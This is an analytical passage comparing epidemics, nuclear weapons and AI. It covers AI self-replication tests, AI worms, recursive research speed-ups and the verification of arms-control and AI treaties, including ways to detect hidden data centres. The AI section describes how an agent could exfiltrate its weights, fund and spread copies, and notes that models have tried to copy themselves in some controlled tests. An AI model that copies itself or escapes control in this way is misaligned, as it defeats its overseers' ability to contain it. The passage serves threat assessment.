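The formula does not include the number of people infected at the start. At R = 2, starting with 1,000 infections instead of one puts the epidemic about ten generations ahead but hardly changes the total number infected, whereas using 1,000 nuclear warheads instead of one would turn a local disaster into a war. Lethality is not in the formula either. If a disease infected 80% of the world's 8.3 billion people and killed 1% of those infected, about 66 million people would die.

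Real epidemics rarely match the formula. It assumes that nobody is immune at the start, that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, that recovery gives lasting immunity, and that neither people's behavior nor the pathogen changes during the epidemic.

If half the population is already immune to a disease with an R of 2, an outbreak can't take off. People also differ in how many contacts they have. Those with many contacts tend to catch a disease early and then become immune, which slows its spread more than the formula predicts and usually lowers the total number of people infected.

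Luck matters most at the beginning of an outbreak. If each infected person infects two others on average (R = 2) and everyone is equally infectious, an outbreak that starts with a single case has about a 20% chance of dying out. In the 2003 SARS outbreak, a few people caused most of the infections and most infected people infected nobody. With that much variation, an outbreak that starts with a single case dies out about three-quarters of the time, even at R = 3.

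People also change their behaviour when they see others dying. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Ebola could reach 1.4 million cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January if nothing changed. The whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases. The estimate was reasonable for a constant R, but R fell, partly because of international aid and partly because families stopped washing the bodies of their dead.

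Evolution can make an epidemic more or less harmful. The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, which appeared in late 2021, infected many people who were immune to earlier variants, so many caught the disease more than once. In 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus to control Australia's rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years milder strains had taken over, because rabbits that survived longer gave the virus more time to spread. The rabbits also evolved some resistance. A pathogen that spreads mainly before its victims fall seriously ill would be under much less pressure to become milder.

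None of this applies to anthrax, whose R is effectively zero. Anthrax therefore fits Joy's division by century, which puts biological weapons with the older, non-replicating kind. Contagious diseases such as smallpox don't fit it. The Soviet Union had tonnes of smallpox virus during the Cold War, according to Ken Alibek, a former senior manager of its biological weapons programme. A better dividing line is whether a disease spreads from person to person. Genetic engineering might create worse contagious diseases, but self-replicating ones existed in nature long before it.

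### AI models

In AI, "replication" can mean people copying a model's weights, an AI system copying itself, or AI helping to build a better successor.

AI models usually spread the way other useful files do, through people copying them. A terabyte of model weights takes a little over two hours to transfer at a gigabit per second, and a popular open-weight model can have millions of downloads. But someone has to decide to make each copy, and a copy does nothing until somebody runs it.

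An AI agent that replicated autonomously would obtain its own weights, gain access to another computer and start a copy of itself there, which could then do the same. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, covers the steps of this process separately: obtaining money and computing power, getting weights out of a developer's systems, setting up a copy, and keeping it going. The best models at the time could do many of the tasks involved, such as renting servers and writing programs that spread, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves.

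Models have improved quickly since then. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes AI agents breaking into computers and copying themselves onto them, including a chain of copies on machines in different places. According to the paper, even attackers with few resources may soon be able to release such agents. It also cites AISI's finding that success on replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

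A person who wants to release an AI worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer with a model directing it, only needs a model that is able to replicate. An AI system would also need some reason to start replicating by itself. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests. Models have tried to copy themselves in other controlled tests, but typically when something specific in the situation prompted them, and the 2026 paper suggests that current systems may have no lasting drive to replicate. These findings offer some reassurance about accidental replication but very little about worms that people release deliberately.

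If each copy makes another in a time d, the number of running copies grows as

N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/d)

until it reaches a ceiling. The ceiling is roughly the smaller of two numbers:

chips within reach ÷ chips per copy

money available per hour ÷ hourly cost per copy

If each copy needs eight specialised chips and the agent can break into datacentres with 100,000 of them in total, it could run at most 12,500 copies. Starting from one copy, it would reach that limit in fewer than 14 doublings. Faster copying would get it there sooner but would not raise the limit.

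Cost limits how far AI agents can replicate on rented hardware. At $30 an hour for each copy, 10,000 copies cost $7.2 million a day. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that steals money as North Korea's hackers do and spends it on more copies in scattered datacentres. This could continue only while the average copy brought in more than it cost to run, a threshold much like R = 1 in an epidemic. Agents that use stolen hardware avoid the rental cost, but the owners may detect them from the electricity bill.

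A pathogen has far more potential hosts than a self-replicating AI model. It can infect billions of people, and births keep adding people who have no immunity. The largest AI models can run only on specialised machines, most of which belong to a few companies. Smaller models could run on many millions of ordinary computers, so the limit on the number of copies rises as developers make small models more capable. Fixing a security flaw works like immunity, because it protects a machine from any copy that relies on that flaw.

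The number of copies of an AI agent is also a worse guide to harm than the number of infections. Every infection affects a person, but ten thousand copies of an agent might only search for more computers, while a single copy in the control system of a chemical plant could kill people.

Self-replicating programs have done more harm than Joy expected. He spent much of his career on computer networks, and he wrote that replication there at worst disabled a machine or took down a network. The Slammer worm of January 2003, a program of only 376 bytes, at first doubled the number of computers it had infected every 8.5 seconds, and it reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. In 2017 NotPetya, which Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies around the world. It forced hospitals and ports to stop work and caused damage that the US government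 put at about $10 billion, but it was nowhere near a mass killing. An AI worm could reason about what to attack next, which neither program could do, but a large model would take hours to send, whereas Slammer took a fraction of a second.

AI that improves its successors could make harm grow even if the number of copies stayed the same. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a company that makes 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Together, the copies design the next generation, which designs the one after. In the researchers' scenario, this speeds up progress only tenfold, but that would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

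A tenfold speed-up is modest for so much labour. The copies would do the work of about a million researchers, a thousandfold increase for a company with 1,000 human researchers. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, that increase would speed up software progress about 45 times with no extra chips. But nobody has tested the formula anywhere near that far from normal conditions, and the copies would also use chips that the company needs for experiments.

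Whether such a process would accelerate or slow down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, a simple model is

software efficiency ∝ (total research so far)^r

When r is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and when it is below 1, progress continues but slows. The number r works like R in an epidemic, except that epidemiologists can estimate R within weeks by counting cases, and nobody has a good measurement of r for AI research done without people.

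Better successors could also raise the limit on replication by needing fewer chips for each copy or earning more money, but they would still need chips. Joy feared machines that could build more machines. He thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, and that robots that make improved copies of themselves would be a small step beyond that. Software cannot yet build its own hardware, because making chips still depends on people. If robots could run the mines, chip factories and power stations without people, the supply of hardware would grow along with the number of copies, and Joy's comparison with the bomb would fit AI much better than it does now.

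## Detecting a weapons programme or an AI project

Building a first nuclear weapon takes years and training a frontier AI model takes months, so outsiders have some time to notice either before anyone can use the result. They can photograph sites from space, track purchases of unusual equipment, measure electricity use, intercept messages and question people who have worked inside. These methods are fairly good at detecting a large facility but much worse at establishing its purpose, because nuclear physics, microbiology and AI all have peaceful uses, and a government can run a weapons programme in a publicly known building.

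### Telling military from civilian use

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain why states have agreed to limit some weapons and not others. They describe each technology by two properties, distinguishability and integration.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how far military and civilian production differ, where and how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version into a military one. A battleship is easy to distinguish because cargo ships don't carry heavy guns and armour. Integration is how widely a technology is used in the armed forces and the economy, and it tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper. Small drones are highly integrated, while nuclear technology has few uses beyond power stations and bombs.

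If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, states need close inspections to catch cheating on an arms control agreement, which Vaynman and Volpe call a detection problem. If the technology is also widely used, those inspections reveal much that has nothing to do with the agreement, which is a disclosure problem. An inspector who visits a drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones also learns how good its batteries are and how many military drones it could make in a war.

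They derive four predictions from this and test them on 24 industrial-era weapons technologies. Some technologies changed category over time, so there are 29 cases.

| Technology | Prediction | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Few obstacles to agreement | 2: long-range rockets since 1970, space technology until 1970 | Agreements on both |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Agreement possible, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology, and biotechnology until 1953 | Agreements on these three, none on early firearms, early rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
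| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Agreement possible, with spying or restricted inspections instead of full access | 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery | Limits of some kind on many of them |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements | 5: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970, biotechnology since 1953 | One agreement, on biological weapons, with no means of verification |

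Long-range missiles show how a change in technology can make an agreement possible. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on them. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Spy satellites had also improved by then, which might explain the agreement just as well. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 US intelligence estimate focused on the physical differences between the rockets, though analysts needed good photographs to use those differences.

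Peaceful and military spacecraft became harder to tell apart. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the US Space Shuttle, the Americans refused, and three rounds of talks ended without an agreement.

The test is weakest on biology. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology get the same scores, since in both fields military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, the weapons have few military uses, and the underlying science has many civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless count chemical technology as inspectable and put biotechnology in the dead zone, because the chemical industry eventually accepted inspections under a 1993 treaty, whereas biotechnology firms fought them. That is a fair account of the history, but it means the prediction is partly based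 on the outcome it is supposed to predict.

### One inspector in three buildings

Suppose an inspector visits an enrichment plant, a fermentation plant and a data centre.

Centrifuges, the tall spinning cylinders in an enrichment plant, prove that a state can enrich uranium, which few states can do. They don't prove what the uranium is for, because the same machines make reactor fuel and bomb material. Enriching uranium to the 4% or so that most reactors use takes about three-quarters of the work of enriching it to 90% for a bomb. Inspectors can learn more by weighing the uranium that enters and leaves, which shows whether any is missing, and by swabbing for dust particles, which can reveal enrichment beyond the declared level. But the particles may have come from elsewhere. In 2003 inspectors found highly enriched particles at Natanz in Iran, and later work supported Iran's explanation that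 most of them had arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad. No measurement at one plant can show whether the state has another elsewhere, or what it will decide to do next year.

Seeing a fermentation tank proves almost nothing, because the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Finding a dangerous organism inside wouldn't prove that the plant makes weapons, because vaccine makers need dangerous organisms too. Inspectors may find nothing in a tank that was used for weapons, because staff can sterilise it before an inspection. Weighing the contents is also of little use. Removing uranium from a plant leaves a gap in the accounts, but a few cells in a stolen vial can grow into a new batch.

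The inspector therefore has to look for things that don't fit the plant's stated business. In 1995, for example, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients on which bacteria grow, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq then admitted that Al Hakam, a plant that supposedly produced animal feed, had made anthrax and botulinum toxin. Few inspectors have had as much freedom as this team, which was in Iraq because the country had lost a war.

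Counting the chips in a data centre gives an upper limit on how much computation the site can have done. Ten thousand H100s, for example, would need more than nine months for a training run of 10^26 operations. Electricity use provides a little more information. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, cites evidence that the pattern of a data centre's power use over time can distinguish training a model from running a finished one.

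AI chips look the same whether they are training a medical chatbot or a model that plans air strikes. To tell the difference, an inspector would need to see data, code or model weights, which may be the owner's most valuable secrets. Even then, the finding might not last, because models can be repurposed. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) gives the example of a medical diagnosis model that someone could adapt for treating battlefield casualties.

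### Nuclear programmes

Nuclear technology scores badly on all four parts of distinguishability, yet nearly every state without nuclear weapons has agreed to inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the technology's low integration, which means that foreign inspectors who study a country's reactors learn little about its tanks, aircraft or wider economy. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they raised no wider security concern. They also thought inspections would help convince Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

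The system that followed works much like a financial audit. Each state declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it. IAEA inspectors then check the accounts, typically every one, three or twelve months depending on the material, and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how they choose what to measure. A thief who takes a lot of material from a few containers leaves large gaps, which quick, rough measurements of many containers will find. A thief who takes a little from many containers leaves small gaps, so inspectors measure a random sample very precisely. If a fraction f of the containers in a large store is short, and inspectors measure n of them,

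chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a tenth of the containers are short of material, inspectors who measure 29 of them have a 95% chance of finding a short one. If only one in a hundred is short, they need to measure about 300 for the same chance. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detection with the most sensitive material.

An audit covers only what the state has declared. Around 1990, Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons in secret facilities while inspectors kept checking its declared ones. After the Gulf War exposed this, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit other sites at a day's notice and take environmental samples. More than half of the states without nuclear weapons have adopted it. The IAEA still can't search a whole country, and it depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

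Nuclear tests are easier to find than secret plants. An underground explosion pushes the rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake comes from rock sliding along a fault, so the two usually produce different patterns of waves. In 1963 seismologists couldn't always tell them apart. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, that the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to settle doubtful cases and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not results from seismology. The treaty signed in 1963 left out underground tests.

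A network of about 300 stations monitors the ground, oceans and air for signs of a nuclear test. A test comes late in a programme, though, and a simple design may not need one. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without having tested its design.

Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear monitoring systems, although earlier and weaker ones missed several secret facilities. The record may be incomplete, because it can't include a programme that nobody has discovered. Still, North Korea is the only state to have built its first bomb since the Iraqi case, and the world knew about its programme long before its first test.

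### Could nuclear programmes become easier to hide?

New technology might help people hiding a programme more than people looking for one. 3D printers can make some centrifuge parts, so a state may not need to buy them abroad, and AI may replace some specialists. But satellites can detect heat from reactors, and software can search images and trade records for suspicious patterns.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, built a model of this race. They give concealment a score P, which starts at 20, and detection a score D, which starts at 50. The chance of catching a secret programme depends on the gap between them:

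chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + exp(0.4 × (P − D)))

Concealment (P) grows quickly and then levels off towards a ceiling of 120, while detection (D) rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve monitoring only after a crisis. At the start, concealment is 30 points behind and detection is almost certain. If concealment gets 10 points ahead, the chance of detection falls to about 12%. In the basic version of the model, states make a secret attempt once every 20 years on average. The table compares slow improvements in detection with a crash programme of three large ones.

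| Concealment technology doubles every | Concealment overtakes detection after | Chance of an undetected attempt within ten years | Chance with a crash programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6.3 years | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 4.4 years | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | 1.1 years | 33% | 32% |

Allison and Herzog also tried a version in which states attempt it more often once hiding looks easy. The chance in the fastest case then rises to 76%, or 59% with the crash programme.

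These results depend almost entirely on when concealment overtakes detection, which the assumptions guarantee will happen eventually. Concealment (P) can rise to 120, while detection (D) never exceeds 59, or 82 with the crash programme. The reassuring 0.3% depends on ending the calculation at ten years, because on the same assumptions concealment would overtake detection about four months later unless governments improved monitoring again.

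As Allison and Herzog say, the model is a way to organise thinking, not a forecast. It gives a reason to improve detection early, because a good sensor is of little use once a programme has finished, but it can't show that concealment is improving faster than detection. No software removes the need for uranium and a plant to enrich it, which are what inspectors mostly look for.

### Biological programmes

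Military and civilian biotechnology were hard to tell apart from the start, but the field was small until the middle of the twentieth century. The discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, and of ways to edit genes from 1973, spread it through medicine, farming and industry. Vaynman and Volpe place it in the dead zone from 1953 onward. Inspectors would now have to enter many ordinary laboratories and drug companies, where they would see commercially valuable research.

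The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons. Its negotiators left out verification because it would have required inspections that the Soviet Union would not accept. The United States had already given up its own programme as militarily useless and assumed that the Soviets had little reason to cheat.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a vaccine plant and a weapons plant look much the same from above.

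The best outside clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. The United States suspected a leak. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent Western scientists found this plausible, since anthrax occurs naturally in livestock. The dispute lasted more than a decade.

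Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme mainly from people. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited several sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts still called the work peaceful. Ken Alibek, the former Biopreparat manager, left for the United States in 1992. That year Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

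A programme with tens of thousands of staff had therefore stayed largely hidden for well over a decade, which is stronger evidence for the dead zone than the diplomatic record alone. A much smaller programme would have fewer potential defectors. The convention still has no standing verification system. Negotiations to add one failed in the early 2000s, and Daley points out that disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls contributed, so the technology wasn't the only cause.

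### AI projects

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. The signs that a system is military would lie deep in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. States would refuse because their armed forces and economies will both use AI for almost everything. Vaynman and Volpe extrapolate to AI in their article's conclusion, and it is not one of the 24 technologies they tested. They also left out computer chips and supercomputers, since neither is a weapon by itself.

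Later work on verifying AI agreements is more hopeful, largely because inspectors would enforce a limit on the size of training runs, whatever their purpose, instead of a ban on military AI. They would mostly have to account for chips and would not need to find out what each model is for. Hickey finds civilian and military uses hard to separate at every stage of a model's development, but considers compute the most promising input to monitor.

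Baker made an early version of this case in 2023, arguing that with enough preparation the main difficulties would be no worse than those that states overcame in nuclear arms control. Nearly all states disclose where their nuclear power facilities are. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons and let inspectors in to count them. Baker roughly estimated that inspecting large AI data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. However, much of the argument depends on that preparation. Someone first had to develop secure ways to check what a chip had done without exposing the owner's data, and governments cared far less about AI than about nuclear war.

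Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out what those preparations would involve. For declared data centres, they propose a method close to the IAEA's material accounting. The owner reports what the chips did. Inspectors rerun parts of the reported work on a separate computer that both sides trust, and check that the results match. They then compare the total reported work with the amount implied by the site's power use. A large difference would suggest a hidden training run, much as missing plutonium suggests a hidden bomb. Separate checks could come from security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and spying. The methods that rely on people could start soon, but many of the technical ones don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined cheat.

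### Hidden data centres

All of this fails if a state can train a model somewhere else. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that the chance of spotting a secret data centre depends mainly on its size. A site with chips equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. It fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but its cooling equipment stands out in satellite images because it would normally serve a much larger building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

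These results apply to owners who aren't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Sales records help to set an upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest could be traced too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which is enough for ten sites of 100,000.

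A state could also try to hide the electricity supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) argues that the seabed is a less likely hiding place than an underground site or a disguised factory, mainly because large training runs need constant repairs. One of Meta's runs, on 16,384 chips, was interrupted about every three hours.

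Electricity meters can reveal AI chips that have been split among many small sites to avoid detection by satellite. Parshall considers clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered. Each cluster draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American homes, and does so day and night, whereas most businesses use far less power when they are closed. Utilities have found similar loads before. Cannabis growers in British Columbia once stole power at what Parshall estimates were about 4,000 sites of similar size, and the local utility cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power entering each part of the grid with the power recorded by customers' meters.

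A more careful cheat would connect each cluster to the electricity meter of a business that already uses at least five times as much power. About 235,000 American sites are large enough. Finishing a run of 10^26 operations within two years would take clusters at about 130 of them. Under the formula for sampling nuclear containers, with f equal to 130/235,000, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster in that time. The US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

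For a run of 10^25 operations, the cheat needs only 13 sites, and the number of inspections rises to about 24,000 a year, or about 40,000 if small clusters can hide in much larger businesses. These figures assume that every inspector who visits the right building finds the chips.

Parshall's figures are much more encouraging than Koopmanschap and Barten's because Parshall considers a different kind of cheater, a private group in a country whose government wants to catch it and can trust the meters. A government hiding its own project could falsify the readings and keep foreign inspectors away from the site, so its rivals would again have to rely on evidence from satellites, chip sales and informants.

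### What monitoring gives away

States might reject even a monitoring system that worked well. Daley imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare all training runs above a certain size. To check a declaration, each side would want to know how many chips the other has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The same information could reveal how fast a country can gather computing power for an emergency, which sites do secret work and how often a laboratory runs experiments. Better analysis increases this risk, because AI that is good at spotting a forbidden run is also good at extracting secrets from harmless-looking records, including those collected years earlier.

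Daley thinks this could become a cycle. A state that fears being spied on shares less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand closer inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

The Soviet Union rejected inspections as espionage in the early 1970s but accepted very intrusive ones in 1987, so such fears can ease when relations improve. But a data centre holds more commercial secrets than a missile base. Daley proposes monitoring that lets the inspected state confirm exactly what information left the building. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state's intelligence services. Vaynman and Volpe's disclosure problem is therefore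 still a serious objection to the hopeful view, even though counting chips avoids much of their detection problem.

### When the threshold stops working

Inspectors also need a stable idea of what they are looking for, and a limit on compute goes out of date as algorithms improve. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today will need fewer than 300 in two years. A project whose site would now stand out in satellite images could then fit in a few shipping containers. Governments could lower the legal limit to keep up, but by Parshall's figures, cutting it from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would require about nine times as many inspections.

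A limit on training also misses abilities that developers add later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower task, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Developers can also use a strong model's answers to train a smaller one, or let a finished model spend longer reasoning about each problem. Longer reasoning may be the easiest of these to monitor, because doing it at a large scale takes many chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that dangerous amounts might be possible only on big clusters that inspectors already watch.

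Some governments might decide they must restrict AI research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that this research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only the chips and data centres leave much physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips. Inspectors would have to rely heavily on informants and interviews, as Western governments did with Biopreparat.

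## Noticing an event and tracing its source

If inspectors miss a secret weapons programme, or a laboratory or AI company has an accident, the first evidence may be the harm itself. Someone then has to notice it, decide whether it was natural, accidental or deliberate, find the source, and convince other people. A nuclear explosion is the easiest event to notice and usually the easiest to trace. Outbreaks take longer to notice, and investigators may never agree on where one began. The company that runs an AI model may know what happened long before the victim does.

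### Nuclear explosions

A nuclear explosion in a city would be obvious. Satellites can also identify one in a remote place by its double flash, which occurs because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Nuclear explosions do not occur naturally, and warheads are very hard to set off by accident, so the main uncertainty would be who was responsible and on whose orders they acted.

When an explosion happens in a remote place, it can be hard to establish whether it was nuclear and who caused it. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa. A White House panel concluded that it probably wasn't a nuclear test, but many intelligence analysts thought it was and suspected Israel. No government has admitted to a test. Searchers found very little debris, whereas a bomb in a city would leave plenty.

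Satellites can detect the heat of a missile's engine and so locate its launch. A bomb hidden in a ship or lorry has no such heat signal, and investigators would need nuclear forensics, the study of nuclear material for evidence of where it came from. *Nuclear Forensics* (Chichester, 2024) applies the term both to material intercepted intact and to the debris of an explosion.

The most useful evidence comes from isotopes, versions of an element whose atoms differ in weight. Uranium-236 barely exists in nature, so finding it suggests that some of the uranium has been through a reactor. The longer plutonium stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 it contains. Bomb designers don't want this isotope, so a low share of it suggests that someone made the plutonium for weapons.

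Plutonium also reveals its age. Half of any plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Purifying plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then gives the time t, in years, since purification:

americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

A ratio of 0.5, for example, means someone purified the plutonium about 8.4 years ago, so a country whose only suitable plant opened five years ago can't have purified it.

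An explosion splits some of these atoms and changes others, so scientists have to work backwards from the debris. American laboratories have inferred key features of a bomb's design this way in exercises, according to the National Research Council's *Nuclear Forensics* (2010). They had advance notice and fairly good data, but the full analysis still took longer than officials wanted. The first real case went well, though there was only one plausible suspect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, American aircraft collected the debris, and President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics* says the sciences involved are now called nuclear forensics.

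When several countries are suspected, scientists need samples or records from each country's plants to compare with the debris, and the American collection has gaps. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) found that the work had improved since 2010 but was still underfunded in most areas. It warned that good forensics might be needed to prevent retaliation against the wrong country. Even a perfect match would identify only the maker of the material, which may have been stolen.

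### Could a state secretly give terrorists a bomb?

In *The Sham of All Fears*, a summary of their journal article, Lieber and Press (2013) argue that Washington's debate about attribution focuses too much on isotopes. They consider a state that gives terrorists a nuclear weapon to avoid retaliation. A leader who didn't fear retaliation could attack directly, so using terrorists makes sense only if the state is likely to stay anonymous.

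There has never been a nuclear terrorist attack, so researchers studied non-nuclear ones, using a database of more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008. Investigators traced about 73% of the attacks that killed 100 people or more. They traced 36 of the 37 attacks (97%) that killed at least ten people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. For attacks with four deaths or fewer, the rate was only 40% (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains*, 2013). Governments look much harder for the culprits when more people die.

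Once the terrorists are identified, the next step is to identify their sponsor. A state that gave terrorists a nuclear weapon would want a group that it had trusted for years and that could keep the secret indefinitely. Few such groups exist, and most have one or two sponsors. In 2013 Pakistan was the only country that both sponsored terrorism and had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. The list of suspects has since grown. By mid-2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for several bombs if enriched further.

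Most of the evidence in past cases came from ordinary intelligence and police work. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, an International Security policy brief by the same two researchers, lists phone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants and tips from allies.

The 97% figure is uncertain. It comes from only 37 attacks, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. The database also records whom people blamed, who may not have been the actual attackers. And many terrorists want the credit, whereas a state's secret agents would try hard to avoid it. Press answers part of this by noting that the United States had firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001 to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them.

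A more serious problem is that the bomb might not come from a government. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts that a government is very unlikely to hand over a bomb deliberately, but considers theft of bomb material more likely. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, finds the argument that a handover is unlikely convincing overall, but notes that it assumes the supplier is a state. The supplier could instead be an individual like A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad.

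A reader asked Press whether a government could blame a rogue officer for an attack and escape the worst of the retaliation. Press imagined an adviser proposing this plan to Iran's supreme leader, and predicted that the adviser would be hanged, because no sane leader would bet the country on an enemy believing such a story. This is a good answer about a leader planning an attack, but it is less useful to a government whose city has just been destroyed, because the story about a rogue officer would sometimes be true.

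### Sverdlovsk

A biological release may go unnoticed until people fall ill, which can take days or weeks. If the disease is contagious, it spreads in the meantime.

The 1979 outbreak at Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat, is the best-documented case of a leak traced to a weapons laboratory. Outsiders were slow to notice it. After reports appeared in the Western press, American analysts re-examined satellite images from the previous spring. According to the National Security Archive, they found possible signs of a serious accident, such as roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19.

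*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the outbreak without the hospital records, which the KGB had confiscated. It draws on gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and an official list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. Meselson's team also interviewed relatives, friends and survivors to find out where the victims had been in early April.

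Of the 66 patients who could be placed on a map, 60 had worked, lived or attended army classes in a narrow strip about four kilometres long. Compound 19 was at its northern end. Sheep and cows had died of anthrax in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Weather records helped date the release. Five of the victims lived and worked outside the strip but had attended reserve classes inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Between these dates, the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday, and it rarely blew that way for the rest of the month. Contaminated meat could hardly explain a line of victims that matched one day's wind, and autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

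One day's release caused nearly six weeks of new cases. People most often fell ill nine or ten days after exposure, but one person who died stayed well for 43 days. An investigator who had only the dates of illness could easily have suspected a continuing source, such as meat. Between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores may have escaped.

Meselson and colleagues could not say what the laboratory was doing or why the spores escaped. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) report in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* that local accounts blame a problem with air filters during maintenance. The team reconstructed the strain's genome from two victims' preserved tissue and found no evidence of genetic engineering. That result is equally consistent with a weapons plant growing a natural strain and with diseased livestock, so the map was much better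 evidence of the source than the genome.

### The anthrax letters

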